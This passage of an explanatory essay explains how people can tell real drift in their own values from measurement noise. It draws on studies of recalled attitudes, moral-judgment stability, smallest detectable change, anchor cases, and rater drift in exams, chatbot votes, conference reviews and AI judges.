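The survey Smith used interviewed different people in 1972 and 1982, so his comparison can show that a generation misremembered but not how much any one person did. Checking individuals requires a panel study, which returns to the same people. Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, compared observed with recalled opinions using a panel study that began with 1,669 American high-school seniors in 1965 and returned to them in 1973 and 1982. Wolfe and Williams list his result among those in which people's recollections of their past political opinions leaned towards the opinions they held when asked.

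In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation that fits both projection and invented change. He suggested that people asked about an old attitude start from their present one, then apply a theory about whether they are likely to have changed. People who assume they have always thought the same way recall an attitude that matches their present one, while those who believe everyone was more prejudiced back then recall a prejudice they may not have had. The woman who gives 3% could make either mistake about her earlier standard, which was 10%. She might remember always thinking that a few percent was plenty, or thinking when she was young that 20% was the least a decent person could do.

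These findings may exaggerate the problem for deeply held values. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions varied almost at random over time, as though they had no real opinion. Someone who never had a settled view on busing has little to remember, so a mismatch between two answers isn't a sign of drift. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because they expected students, few of whom had children, to be uncommitted. Smith thought people could probably report a past attitude almost as reliably as a current one if they had held it firmly and perhaps defended it in arguments.

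Most people's standards of kindness or fairness have never come up in an argument. Smith cites a study in which elderly men in Iowa tried to recall answers they had given ten years earlier. Depending on the question, between 23% and 88% of the men remembered correctly, and their errors tended to make them look better.

### When the examples become rarer

A standard can also shift within one sitting. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began showing some students fewer blue ones, and those students started to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. This is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category when examples of it become scarce.

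The effect remained when the experimenters told participants that blue dots would definitely become less common, when they asked participants to be consistent, and even when they paid them for consistency. When the experimenters made blue dots more common instead, the category of blue shrank.

The experiment that came closest to studying a change in values tested ethical judgments. The team wrote several hundred short proposals for studies on human volunteers, and 361 people recruited online rated whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. The team used these ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant described as a natural remedy for itching that would in fact make them itch. Then 84 students acted as an ethics board, and each approved or rejected 240 proposals.

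At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. That share stayed the same for half the students. For the others, the team reduced it in steps after the 96th proposal, until it was about 4% for the last 72 proposals. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the students who saw a constant mix judged them much as before. Both groups read the same number of proposals, so boredom or practice can't fully explain the difference. The estimated effect was 5.10, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.09 to 7.10, which is well above zero. The estimate does not measure how many points the students' standard moved.

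It is unclear how much this reveals about values. A student who has rejected a third of the proposals and then sees a long run of harmless ones may suspect that he is being careless and look harder for something to reject. His approach to the task would then have changed, but not how much he cares about deceiving volunteers. The students also judged for only about an hour, and the tests with warnings and payment used only dots. The open-science group FORRT has called for collaborators on a replication in *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry in its list of studies to repeat.

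Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that the shift sometimes makes perfect sense, and mentioned an emergency room doctor. On a quiet night, the doctor can reasonably treat an injury immediately that would have to wait on a busy night. Levari and colleagues contrast a shopper who accepts speckled bananas when yellow ones run out with a police officer who starts treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime declines. The shopper is right to adjust, but the officer is supposed to apply a fixed standard.

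If the effect carries over to ordinary life, people who improve their surroundings may never feel that they have. A charity that has driven out serious misconduct could find as many offences as ever, because its staff now count smaller ones. The reverse would be more dangerous for someone trying to stay true to their values. A person who moves into an industry where kickbacks are common may come to count fewer of them as corrupt, much as the forum contributor in San Francisco got used to extreme differences in wealth. Introspection would not help much in either situation, since each new judgement would seem to be about the case at hand.

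### What a record made at the time supplies

Smith could detect the errors in people's memories only because the survey had kept the answers from 1972. The 1982 interviews alone would have suggested that support for laws against interracial marriage had fallen from 47.0% to 40.5% within the same generations, but the actual 1972 figure was 39.3%. Asking more people in 1982, or asking them to think harder, would not have corrected the error, because the respondents would have shared the same assumptions about how attitudes had changed.

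A dated rating serves the same purpose for one person. If the manager wrote down his first 6, he can't later persuade himself that it was a 4 or an 8. But the number alone doesn't record what he meant by it, and the then-test still relies on his memory of how he behaved.

He can rely much less on memory by recording what he was rating as well as the rating. Suppose he wrote in the first January that he had given the best shifts to his friends, had apologised to a clerk he blamed unfairly, and thought this deserved a 6. A year later he can read the description and rate the same conduct again. If he now gives it a 4, the difference can't come from misremembering what he did, so a change in his standard is a much more likely explanation than before. But he may have left out whatever didn't trouble him at the time, such as how he spoke to the cleaners. If he has since come to care about that,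 he can't learn from the record how he behaved and must rely on memory again.

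## Recording a value snapshot and telling drift from noise

The manager's note held a rating and a description of what he had done. A record meant to last for decades can also include ratings of general principles, verdicts on particular cases, forced choices between two options, written reasons, and a log of conduct. Each preserves something the others lose. Whichever a person uses, some answers will differ a week later even though their values haven't changed. They need to know how many answers change this way before they can call a difference drift.

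### What to put in the record

Ratings of principles are the quickest to collect. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to compare people's moral outlooks, people rate how strongly they agree with short statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. A few dozen ratings cover a wide range of principles, but they don't record what people took the words to mean. A man might agree strongly at twenty, when he is thinking of dogs, and just as strongly at fifty, when he is also thinking of hens in cages. His two ratings would match even though his view had changed a good deal.

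Verdicts on specific cases are less open to reinterpretation than general statements. The woman who wrote "10% of income" later took "income" to mean what was left after rent and childcare. If she had instead judged whether someone who earns 60,000 a year and gives 1,800 has done enough, that change would have made no difference. But a single case covers very little, and if she gives her verdict on a scale from 1 to 7, what those numbers mean to her can change too.

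A forced choice avoids the scale. She reads about two patients and says which of them should get the only available kidney. But her answer doesn't show how strongly she prefers that patient, so a choice she would defend to anyone looks the same as one she made almost indifferently. Asking how sure she is would recover some of this information.

Written reasons preserve the beliefs behind an answer, if people give the reasons that actually moved them. A log of conduct, such as bank statements or a diary, depends least on a person's view of herself. But conduct can change while values stay the same, as the early counts of effective altruists showed.

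The later record has to use the same format as the first. *Moral preference reversals*, a set of six studies with 719 participants, compares killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People thought the direct killing was worse when they rated the two acts separately, but the difference reversed when they judged the acts side by side. Someone who rates cases one at a time at age twenty-five and compares them in pairs at thirty-five could therefore find a reversal that comes entirely from the layout. Wording can also affect verdicts. All the evidence for this came from comparing different people until Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four such effects on the same people in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

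### The same dilemmas a week later

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) measured how much moral verdicts vary over about a week. The study gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can cause one death to save other people. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can push a switch that sends it into a room with one. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). They answered again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

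The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged .66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly and 0 that they didn't help predict them. About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning that a person who had said the character should act now said the character should not, or vice versa. These reversals ranged from 8% of cases for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for the gas leak. More than half of participants (54%) reversed at least one verdict, usually on just one or two dilemmas, so a few erratic people did not cause most of the reversals.

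To test whether people had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas during the week, the researchers asked everyone back for a third round, and 241 people gave usable answers. A change of mind based on a reason should normally last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had nearly five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. People who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness or reflection were not consistently more likely to change their answers.

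The researchers also asked participants whether they had changed their minds. About 16% said they had done so about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. Those who said so and did change a rating accounted for 17% of all the changes between the first two rounds. This was roughly proportional to their numbers, so the reports seemed to carry almost no information. Reasons may have played a larger part than this suggests, because people are often wrong about why they judge as they do, but none of the three tests found much sign of it.

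Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, checked whether people's answers about principles are steadier than their answers to odd dilemmas about runaway railway cars. The data, which other researchers had collected, came from 127 people who rated the statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. Over the first interval, two and a half years, between 13% and 20% of ratings crossed the midpoint, depending on the type of principle. Over the second, about one year, 10–15% did. For the dilemmas, 12–14% of ratings had crossed the midpoint in a week.

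Comparing only the first and last of one's own records would therefore be misleading. A man who finds that he has reversed his position on 15% of moral principles since his early thirties will probably attribute it to experience, but he might have reversed about as many if he had repeated the questionnaire a week later. The higher rate over the longer interval could reflect some real change, but it doesn't have to, because the dilemma ratings also became steadier the second time, even though both of their intervals were a week.

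### Choosing who gets the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions more often. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which analysed responses from 52 people, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time spent waiting and number of elderly dependents. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients swapping sides and their features listed in a new order.

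The researchers define a person's stability on a pair of patients as the percentage of presentations in which the person made their more frequent choice. Someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 presentations is 80% stable. Stability was at least 99% when almost everyone agreed on the right patient, and 86–88% on the three pairs that divided people. The abstract reports instability of around 10–18% on controversial pairs across both studies, but the results for the individual pairs are 10–14%.

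Boerstler and colleagues used all of each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature. People's choices were least stable when these weights made the two patients nearly equal. A person who thinks that two patients have equal claims can choose either one on different days without having changed her values. Haste doesn't explain the instability, because participants took longer over the choices that departed from their usual one (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). Slips of the finger are also unlikely, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

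People also differed widely in how stable their choices were. On the controversial pairs, some always made the same choice and others did no better than 50%. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. They found similar instability, about 6–20%, with more of it where more considerations pulled in opposite directions. They also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. For some participants the later models used fewer features, as though the person were weighing fewer things. Others changed with no clear pattern. The first group is hard to distinguish from people whose values have changed, because their answers also move in a consistent direction, but they may only be tired of the task.

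### The smallest change that stands out

Doctors face the same problem when a patient's pain score drops from 6 to 5 and they want to know whether the treatment worked. They usually use the smallest detectable change, which is the smallest difference between two scores that measurement error alone would rarely produce. *Structural and Psychometric Properties of Neck Pain Questionnaires Through Patient-Reported Outcome Measures*, a review of neck pain questionnaires, gives the two-step formula.

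Suppose that each rating is the sum of a person's settled view and a random error. If nobody's settled view changes between two sittings, the correlation r between them is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between people. The remaining share, 1 − r, is error. Let SD be the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread across people. Then the typical error in one rating is

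standard error = SD × √(1 − r)

A comparison involves two ratings, each with its own error. The variances of independent errors add up, so the typical error in the difference is √2 times as large. About 95% of differences will lie within 1.96 times that amount if the errors follow a bell curve, which gives

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − r)

With the correlation of .66 from the dilemmas, the smallest change that stands out from noise is 1.96 × 1.414 × 0.583 × SD, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The shifts that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report imply a standard deviation of about two points on their seven-point scale, so a single rating has to move by more than three points. A woman's move from 2 to 5 on the gas leak dilemma is therefore within the noise, even though she has changed sides.

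If she averages her ratings of six dilemmas and their errors are independent, the error shrinks by a factor of √6, and the smallest detectable change falls from 1.6 to about 0.66 standard deviations of a single rating. But errors from one sitting may not be independent, because a harsh mood that evening may affect all six ratings. The table shows the smallest detectable change, in standard deviations of a single rating, when the errors are independent and when those from the same sitting correlate at .2, a figure chosen for illustration.

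| Ratings averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at .2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.74 |

When errors are correlated, going from 24 questions to 100 barely helps, because the same mood affects every answer. She would do better to spread the questions over several evenings.

Averages also cancel. If she has become gentler towards animals and harsher towards strangers, the two changes may leave her average where it was.

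The threshold for detecting a shift in a group's average is the threshold for one person divided by the square root of the number of members, as in *Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale and PROMIS® Ability to Participate*, a study of rehabilitation patients. A charity whose 100 trustees and staff all rate one dilemma could detect an average shift of 0.16 standard deviations, a tenth of what one person's rating would need. This too requires independent errors, and colleagues' errors may be correlated if, for example, they all read the same newspaper that morning.

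The formula also assumes that the correlation and the standard deviation come from the same sample, since a group of like-minded people has a lower correlation even when each of them is just as steady as anyone else. It assumes, too, that people's settled views stayed the same between the two sittings. The rehabilitation study tried to ensure this by measuring reliability only in patients who said that they had changed little or not at all. For values, this would bring back the original problem, because people are poor at noticing such changes in themselves. A short interval is a better safeguard, but it isn't perfect. Keswani and colleagues found that the models they fitted to a person's choices agreed less as the time between sessions grew, even within two weeks.

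The formula also assumes that measurement error is the same for everyone. *Assessing the measurement properties of PROMIS Computer Adaptive Tests, short forms*, a study of hip patients, notes that classical test theory makes this assumption. The assumption is plainly false for the people choosing between kidney patients, since some made the same choice every time while others chose as if at random.

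### Counting the choices that flip

With forced choices there is nothing to average, but she can count how many answers differ between two sittings. Suppose that on each of 100 difficult pairs she has a usual choice and makes it 86% of the time, independently at each sitting. Her answers to a pair differ if she makes her usual choice the first time and not the second, or the other way round:

chance of a flip = (0.86 × 0.14) + (0.14 × 0.86) = 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24

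So a person whose values haven't changed should expect to contradict herself on about 24 of the 100 pairs. This is higher than the 14% instability because the unusual answer can come from either sitting.

The count will vary from one comparison to the next, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.24 × 0.76), or about 4.3. Since 24 + 1.96 × 4.3 is a little over 32, only a count above about 32 is a signal. Without drift, a count that high would occur only 2 or 3 times in 100.

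The 24% is an upper limit if her average stability is 86%. If half the pairs were 72% stable and the other half perfectly stable, the average would be the same but she would flip on only 20%. But measured stability overstates how stable she is on pairs where she wavers. A person who tossed a coin for each of twenty presentations would score about 59% rather than 50%, because one patient or the other usually comes out ahead. Moods are also a larger worry here, since a correlation of just .05 between flips on different pairs would raise the threshold from 32 to about 44.

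A threshold high enough to exclude noise also misses some drift. If her usual choice has reversed on 16 of the 100 pairs, she has about an even chance of exceeding 32 flips. It takes around 23 reversed pairs to raise that chance to 80%, so a count under the threshold doesn't rule out drift on fewer pairs than that.

If her answers on clear cases are 99% stable, she should expect only 2 flips in 100, and 6 would be hard to explain by chance. But her values would have to shift a lot before she changed her mind about a clear case. A small shift could change her answer on a close one, so a snapshot should include both kinds.

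### Rules for taking a snapshot

**She should repeat the first snapshot within weeks.** Other people's average of 86% may be far from her own, and two early sittings let her count her own flips before drift has had much time to occur. *Polish adaptation and validation of the hip disability and osteoarthritis outcome score*, a study of a questionnaire for hip patients, gives the usual gap between sittings as two days to three weeks, long enough for people to forget their answers and short enough for their condition not to change. If she repeats the snapshot the next morning, she may remember her answers. Her noise would then look smaller than it is, and ten years later she would get a false alarm, mistaking noise for drift. Her own flip count is also an estimate, so if she finds 24 flips between the early sittings, she should raise the threshold from about 32 to about 34.

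**The snapshot should include many items.** With 10 difficult pairs instead of 100, she would need 6 flips to rule out chance with similar confidence, and if her usual choice had reversed on 6 of the 10, she would see that many flips only half the time. The items should also cover different parts of life, since she can't learn what she thinks she owes her parents from her choices about kidney patients.

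**Keep the original.** Later sittings should go back to the first snapshot, because a baseline that someone continually updates will absorb a slow change.

Before the first comparison, the evaluator should write down which items count, how she will score them and how many flips will trigger an investigation, then leave the paper with someone else. If she waits until she has seen 35 flips to decide whether that is too many, she sets the standard with values that may already have drifted, and she can always dismiss five pairs as badly worded. An anxious evaluator may instead mistake noise for drift. If he tests six dilemmas separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, he has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm and may then fixate on that dilemma.

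She also has to decide how large a change would matter to her, which is different from how large a change she can detect. Medical researchers treat the two separately. For example, *Determination and comparison of the smallest detectable change (SDC)*, a study of shoulder questionnaires, compares the smallest detectable change with the "minimal important change". With enough questions she could detect a shift too small to worry about, while a change she would have found appalling might not stand out if she used only one.

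It helps to record the reasons for each judgment. A count of flips can show that more has changed than noise would explain, but it can't distinguish a person who has learned something from one whose values have drifted.

### How reasons separate learning from drift

Suppose that at twenty-five a woman gives a donated kidney to a patient who would gain twenty years of life rather than to a mother of two who would gain ten. At thirty-five she chooses the mother. This counts as one flip, whatever the cause. She may have read that doctors overestimate how long such transplants last, or she may now care more about children keeping their parents.

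Suppose that at twenty-five, someone chose to treat one patient over another, a mother, and wrote, "I chose him because he gains ten more years." If she later chooses the mother, she can reconsider the choice while assuming that the estimates of years gained are right. If she returns to the first patient, what she learned about the estimates explains the change. If she still chooses the mother, she now weighs years against children differently. Without a record of her old reason, she would not know which belief to hold fixed.

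She can also write down in advance what would change her mind. The woman whose minimum fell from 10% to 3% after she learned that only 60% of her money reached the poor could have written at twenty-five, "if only 60% arrived, I would say 6%". That would have recorded the rule behind her minimum as well as the minimum itself. The note would have explained the fall from 10% to 6%, but not the further fall to 3%. Because she wrote it before the change, her later opinion about what counts as a good reason would not have affected how much of the fall it explained.

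Reasons she gives only afterwards deserve less trust. In the dilemma study, people who said they had changed their minds accounted for barely more of the changes than expected from their share of the participants. A judge whose own values have drifted can also mistake an excuse for a real insight.

Asking for reasons can alter the answers. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments by the psychologist Nyx Ng and colleagues on how reflecting on reasons affects moral judgements. The headline indicates that people who reflected gave more weight to moral norms. If an evaluator writes reasons at the first sitting and skips them at the second, she may see a change that comes from the procedure. The simplest precaution is to make all the choices first, write the reasons afterwards, and do the same every time.

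Even a careful note covers only the reasons she could think of at the time. If at thirty she meets an argument she had never considered, such as that large donations prop up bad governments, she can't tell from the note whether she would have accepted it at twenty-five. But if she took another snapshot in between, she can compare it with the note to check whether her minimum had begun to fall before she heard the argument.

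## Using unchanged cases to tell whether the judge has moved

A snapshot can show that a person's answers have changed, but the things she judges change too. A trustee might rate how well her charity treats the people it serves, giving it a 6 one year and a 7 ten years later. The charity may have improved, or she may have become easier to please. To find out which, she can use an anchor case, an unchanged case that she judges again at later dates. If her verdict on it shifts by more than her answers normally vary when she repeats a question, she has probably changed.

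### The subtraction

At the first date the trustee also reads a two-page description of a shelter in another city and rates it 5. Ten years later she reads the same two pages and gives the shelter a 7. A verdict is conduct minus standard, so

change in verdict on the charity = change in the charity − change in her standard

change in verdict on the shelter = 0 − change in her standard

Subtracting the second line from the first removes her standard:

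change in the charity = change in verdict on the charity − change in verdict on the shelter = 1 − 2 = −1

By her original standard, the charity has become one point worse, even though her rating of it went up. To assess the charity, she has to subtract the two points by which her rating of the shelter rose. If she is studying her own values, those two points are the result she wants, because they mean that her standard has fallen by that amount.

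A second judge cannot replace a set of unchanged cases, because both judges may drift in the same direction. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks the scores that human reviewers gave an AI agent over several months. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, the scores rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month. Scores from the one reviewer who had seen every batch rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, so a change of reviewers is unlikely to have caused the rise. But the paper acknowledges that the scores would look the same whether the agent had changed or the reviewers' standards had drifted together.

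### Old exam scripts

Testing organisations face this problem whenever they reuse an essay question. If the average mark goes up, the pupils may be writing better or the examiners may have become more lenient. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test*, describe rater drift as "changes in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria". Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, describe the usual check, in which the later examiners re-mark a sample of scripts from the earlier year. NCES, the American agency for education statistics, compares the two sets of marks using the rate of exact agreement and two other measures. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* used a re-marking of the first year's test to adjust for the examiners' severity before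 comparing the second year's scores with the first.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) point out in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of scripts can produce a false finding of drift in either direction. In an example adapted from theirs, examiners give each script either a 1 or a 2. They have not become stricter or more lenient, but they mark so erratically that any script is equally likely to get either mark the second time.

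| Scripts the board re-marks | Go up | Go down | Average before | Average after | Examiners seem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones and 50 twos | 25 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | unchanged |
| 10 ones and 90 twos | 5 | 45 | 1.9 | 1.5 | stricter |
| 80 ones and 20 twos | 40 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | more lenient |

The remedy needs a second set of marks from the first year. For the scripts that first got a 2, the board compares these second marks with the later examiners' marks. In the example, half of these scripts get a 1 each time, so there is no sign of drift. The board then does the same for the scripts that first got a 1. In a large simulation, Donoghue and Sgammato found that only this kind of comparison was effective.

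People who pick their own anchors can make the board's mistake, because they tend to choose cases they feel strongly about. If a woman rated all of her anchors 7 on a seven-point scale, noise can only lower those ratings, so ten years later she will seem to have mellowed even if she hasn't. She should choose anchors from across the scale. Her early repeat of the snapshot will also show how far the ratings fall when nothing has drifted.

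### An improvement that disappeared

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. In each round, researchers rated six AI-generated ideas for their own field and one idea from a recent paper by other scientists. This last idea, the anchor, was the same in both rounds, and the researchers did not know that any idea would return. Between rounds, the team tuned an AI evaluator to the first-round ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round, to see whether the researchers would like them better.

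The second batch of AI ideas seemed better than the first, scoring 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. But the score for the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. When the team subtracted the change in each researcher's score for the unchanged idea, the improvement of 0.29 became a decline of 0.16.

The rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant (P = 0.121), although it became so under some ways of removing outliers. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. For the group average, the threshold is about 0.55 (4.4/√63), which is more than the observed rise. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support. The corrected change is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, −0.77 to +0.45, includes both zero and the original gain of 0.29. The tuning may have worked, but the ratings no longer give much reason to think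 so.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the anchor itself, because each researcher had only one. The typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points, which makes 2.24 for the difference between two ratings. If errors are independent, averaging six AI ideas reduces the error in their change to about 0.92. Subtracting the anchor adds its variance:

error after correction = √(0.92² + 2.24²) = 2.42

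Correcting one person's ratings with one anchor makes the result more than two and a half times as noisy. With 24 anchors, the error would be about 1.0. Zhang and colleagues used only one anchor because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes and they did not want to tire people. Someone with only one or two anchors may do better to leave the other ratings uncorrected, unless she has reason to think her standard has moved a long way.

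### Votes on chatbots that stayed the same

A much larger set of judgements comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a request and see answers from two anonymous AI models. They can vote for either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models with fixed versions, so the models served as the unchanged cases.

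The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly. The share rose in all of them, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Harsher voters replacing earlier ones can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within individual voters, by 1.90 points a month among those followed for at least a month. The site identifies voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote.

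The site's overall figures barely reflected the rise in voters' standards. Across all models, including the new ones, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because the models had also improved greatly in between.

These anchors are looser than a fixed text because visitors kept asking the models new questions, and harder questions produce worse answers. The public data omit the requests and answers but include labels for features such as language, subject and difficulty. Adjusting for these features and for conversation length reduced the rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. For easy requests in English, the rise was 1.30 points a month.

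The votes also don't show why people rejected more answers. They may have raised their standards, or they may have read more closely and found mistakes they would have missed in 2023. The difference matters when studying values, because an employer who now notices unfairness he used to overlook may care about fairness as much as before.

Chen and colleagues then tested the subtraction on 18 models. For each model, they estimated how much harsher voters had become month by month, using only pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted this estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, three still did, and one seemed to be getting better.

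### Why comparisons hold steadier

Voters rejected more answers outright but went on preferring the same models. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change on average (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The share had fallen earlier, in the first months of the data, when there were few votes.

A comparison is steadier because the standard cancels:

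verdict on A − verdict on B = (A − standard) − (B − standard) = A − B

A voter can decide which of two answers is better just by comparing them, but to decide whether a single answer is good enough he needs a standard, which can shift without his noticing.

That makes comparisons useful for ranking chatbots, but it is a serious problem for someone watching her own values. At twenty-five, the woman in the giving example thought that a person who gives 10% is more generous than one who gives 3%, and at thirty-five she still thinks so. But the minimum she considers acceptable has fallen by seven percentage points, and a snapshot containing only such comparisons would have missed the change. Chen and colleagues recommend asking each time which answer is better and whether it is acceptable, and a snapshot can include both judgements too.

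When the judge's priorities change, so do her comparisons between cases. Suppose the trustee scores three charities from 0 to 10 on how many people they reach and how kindly they treat them. The clinic gets 9 for reach and 4 for kindness, the hospice gets 4 and 9, and the shelter gets 6 for both. At first, reach counts for 80% of the total. The table shows her overall ratings, and the charities themselves stay the same throughout.

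| | Clinic | Hospice | Shelter (anchor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Ten years later, if she is one point more lenient | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Ten years later, if kindness counts for 80% instead | 5 | 8 | 6 |

If she has only become more lenient, the ranking stays the same, and the shelter's score shows her that she should subtract one point from every score. If her priorities have reversed, the clinic and the hospice swap places in the ranking. The shelter still gets a 6 because it is equally good at both things, so its score doesn't reveal the drift. She would conclude that the clinic had declined by three points and the hospice had improved by three.

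To catch this, she needs some anchors that are strong on reach and weak on kindness, and others that are the reverse. She also has to look at them one by one, because the clinic and the hospice average 6.5 both times.

Priorities may hold fairly steady over a few weeks. Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings of each idea's originality, clarity and six other qualities, and found no significant change in how much each quality counted towards the overall score. There is evidence that the order of priorities changes over several years. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, examined 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted between 2018 and 2025 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In 2018, papers whose abstracts used more long, non-technical words tended to receive higher scores, but by 2025 they no longer did.

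The papers had changed as well, so Zheng compared the reviewers with a fixed judge instead of using unchanged cases. The judge was one family of AI models, which in early 2025 had reviewed papers from all eight years under the same instructions. The figures below show how many standard deviations a paper's score rose for each standard deviation increase in its use of long words.

| | Papers from 2018 | Papers from 2025 |
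|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | +0.142 | −0.015 |
| Fixed AI reviewer | +0.080 | +0.082 |

The yearly figures fluctuate, so Zheng relies on the difference between the two trends, which is significant. Human reviewers kept rewarding abstracts with varied sentence lengths, so they had not stopped responding to style altogether. Anyone who looked only at total scores could have missed the change. Human and AI scores correlated at 0.245, which Zheng considers close to the agreement between two human reviewers.

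The reviewers' values may not have drifted. Once AI could easily produce elaborate prose, long words stopped being a sign of effort. A reviewer who had always valued effort would then have stopped rewarding long words because their beliefs had changed, not their values. Zheng acknowledges that a change of taste would produce the same data.

### A changed judge or a changed product

Companies that sell AI products often use another AI model to score the products' answers. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or an update has changed the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell these apart using a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already scored. After every few new answers from the product, the judge rescores one of the old ones, chosen at random. A change in the product can't affect these saved answers, so if the average gap between the judge's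 scores and the human scores moves, the judge has changed.

Li's test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, at each re-scoring, that the judge has become harsher. With the gap rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each result multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + stake × (average gap at the start − gap now)

The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and must choose the stake before seeing the result. If the average gap at the start was 0.50 and the stake is 1, a gap of 0.40 multiplies the money by 1.1 and a gap of 0.60 multiplies it by 0.9. As long as the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 in 100, by a theorem of Jean Ville. But if the judge has become harsher and the gap settles at 0.40, the money grows by 10% each time and passes 100 units after 49 re-scorings.

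Li runs one such bet for harshness and one for leniency on each of five scoring criteria. Each bet has a 1% risk of a false alarm, so the risk across all ten is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone checks the results. Ordinary significance tests lack this protection. When Li repeated one at the 5% level after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Someone who compares herself with her baseline every birthday also increases her risk of a false alarm, though by less.

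A similar test covers the product's own scores. If only this test raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or soon after the product alarm, the rule attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge's scores are poor evidence against the product. The product may also have become worse, but nobody can tell until someone rechecks the judge against the human scores.

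While the judge stays the same, the rule will wrongly identify it as the cause at most 10% of the time. There is no such guarantee against wrongly identifying the product, because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores and may set off the product alarm first. In one set of simulations where only the judge had changed, the rule identified the product in 48 of 60 runs when it had 50 anchors and used one after every twentieth item. With 200 anchors, and one after every fifth item, it never did. Li also made a real AI judge stricter by changing its instructions. The rule then identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs, provided it waited up to 300 items for the anchor scores to change.

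The same order of checking makes sense for people. A woman who feels that her friends have become selfish should, before ending any friendships, compare her past and present verdicts on unchanged cases, such as the strangers in a ten-year-old text. If she has become harsher about those strangers, she has less reason to trust her impression of her friends, although they may have become selfish too.

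### Where anchors fail

An anchor's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. For example, a case might describe someone who earns 60,000 a year and gives away 1,800. After twenty years of 3% inflation, 60,000 buys only what about 33,000 bought at the start. A woman who once thought this person gave too little may now think he gives enough because his income buys less, even if her standard hasn't changed. She could have prevented the confusion by describing his income as twice the average, or by recording the date and some typical prices with the case.

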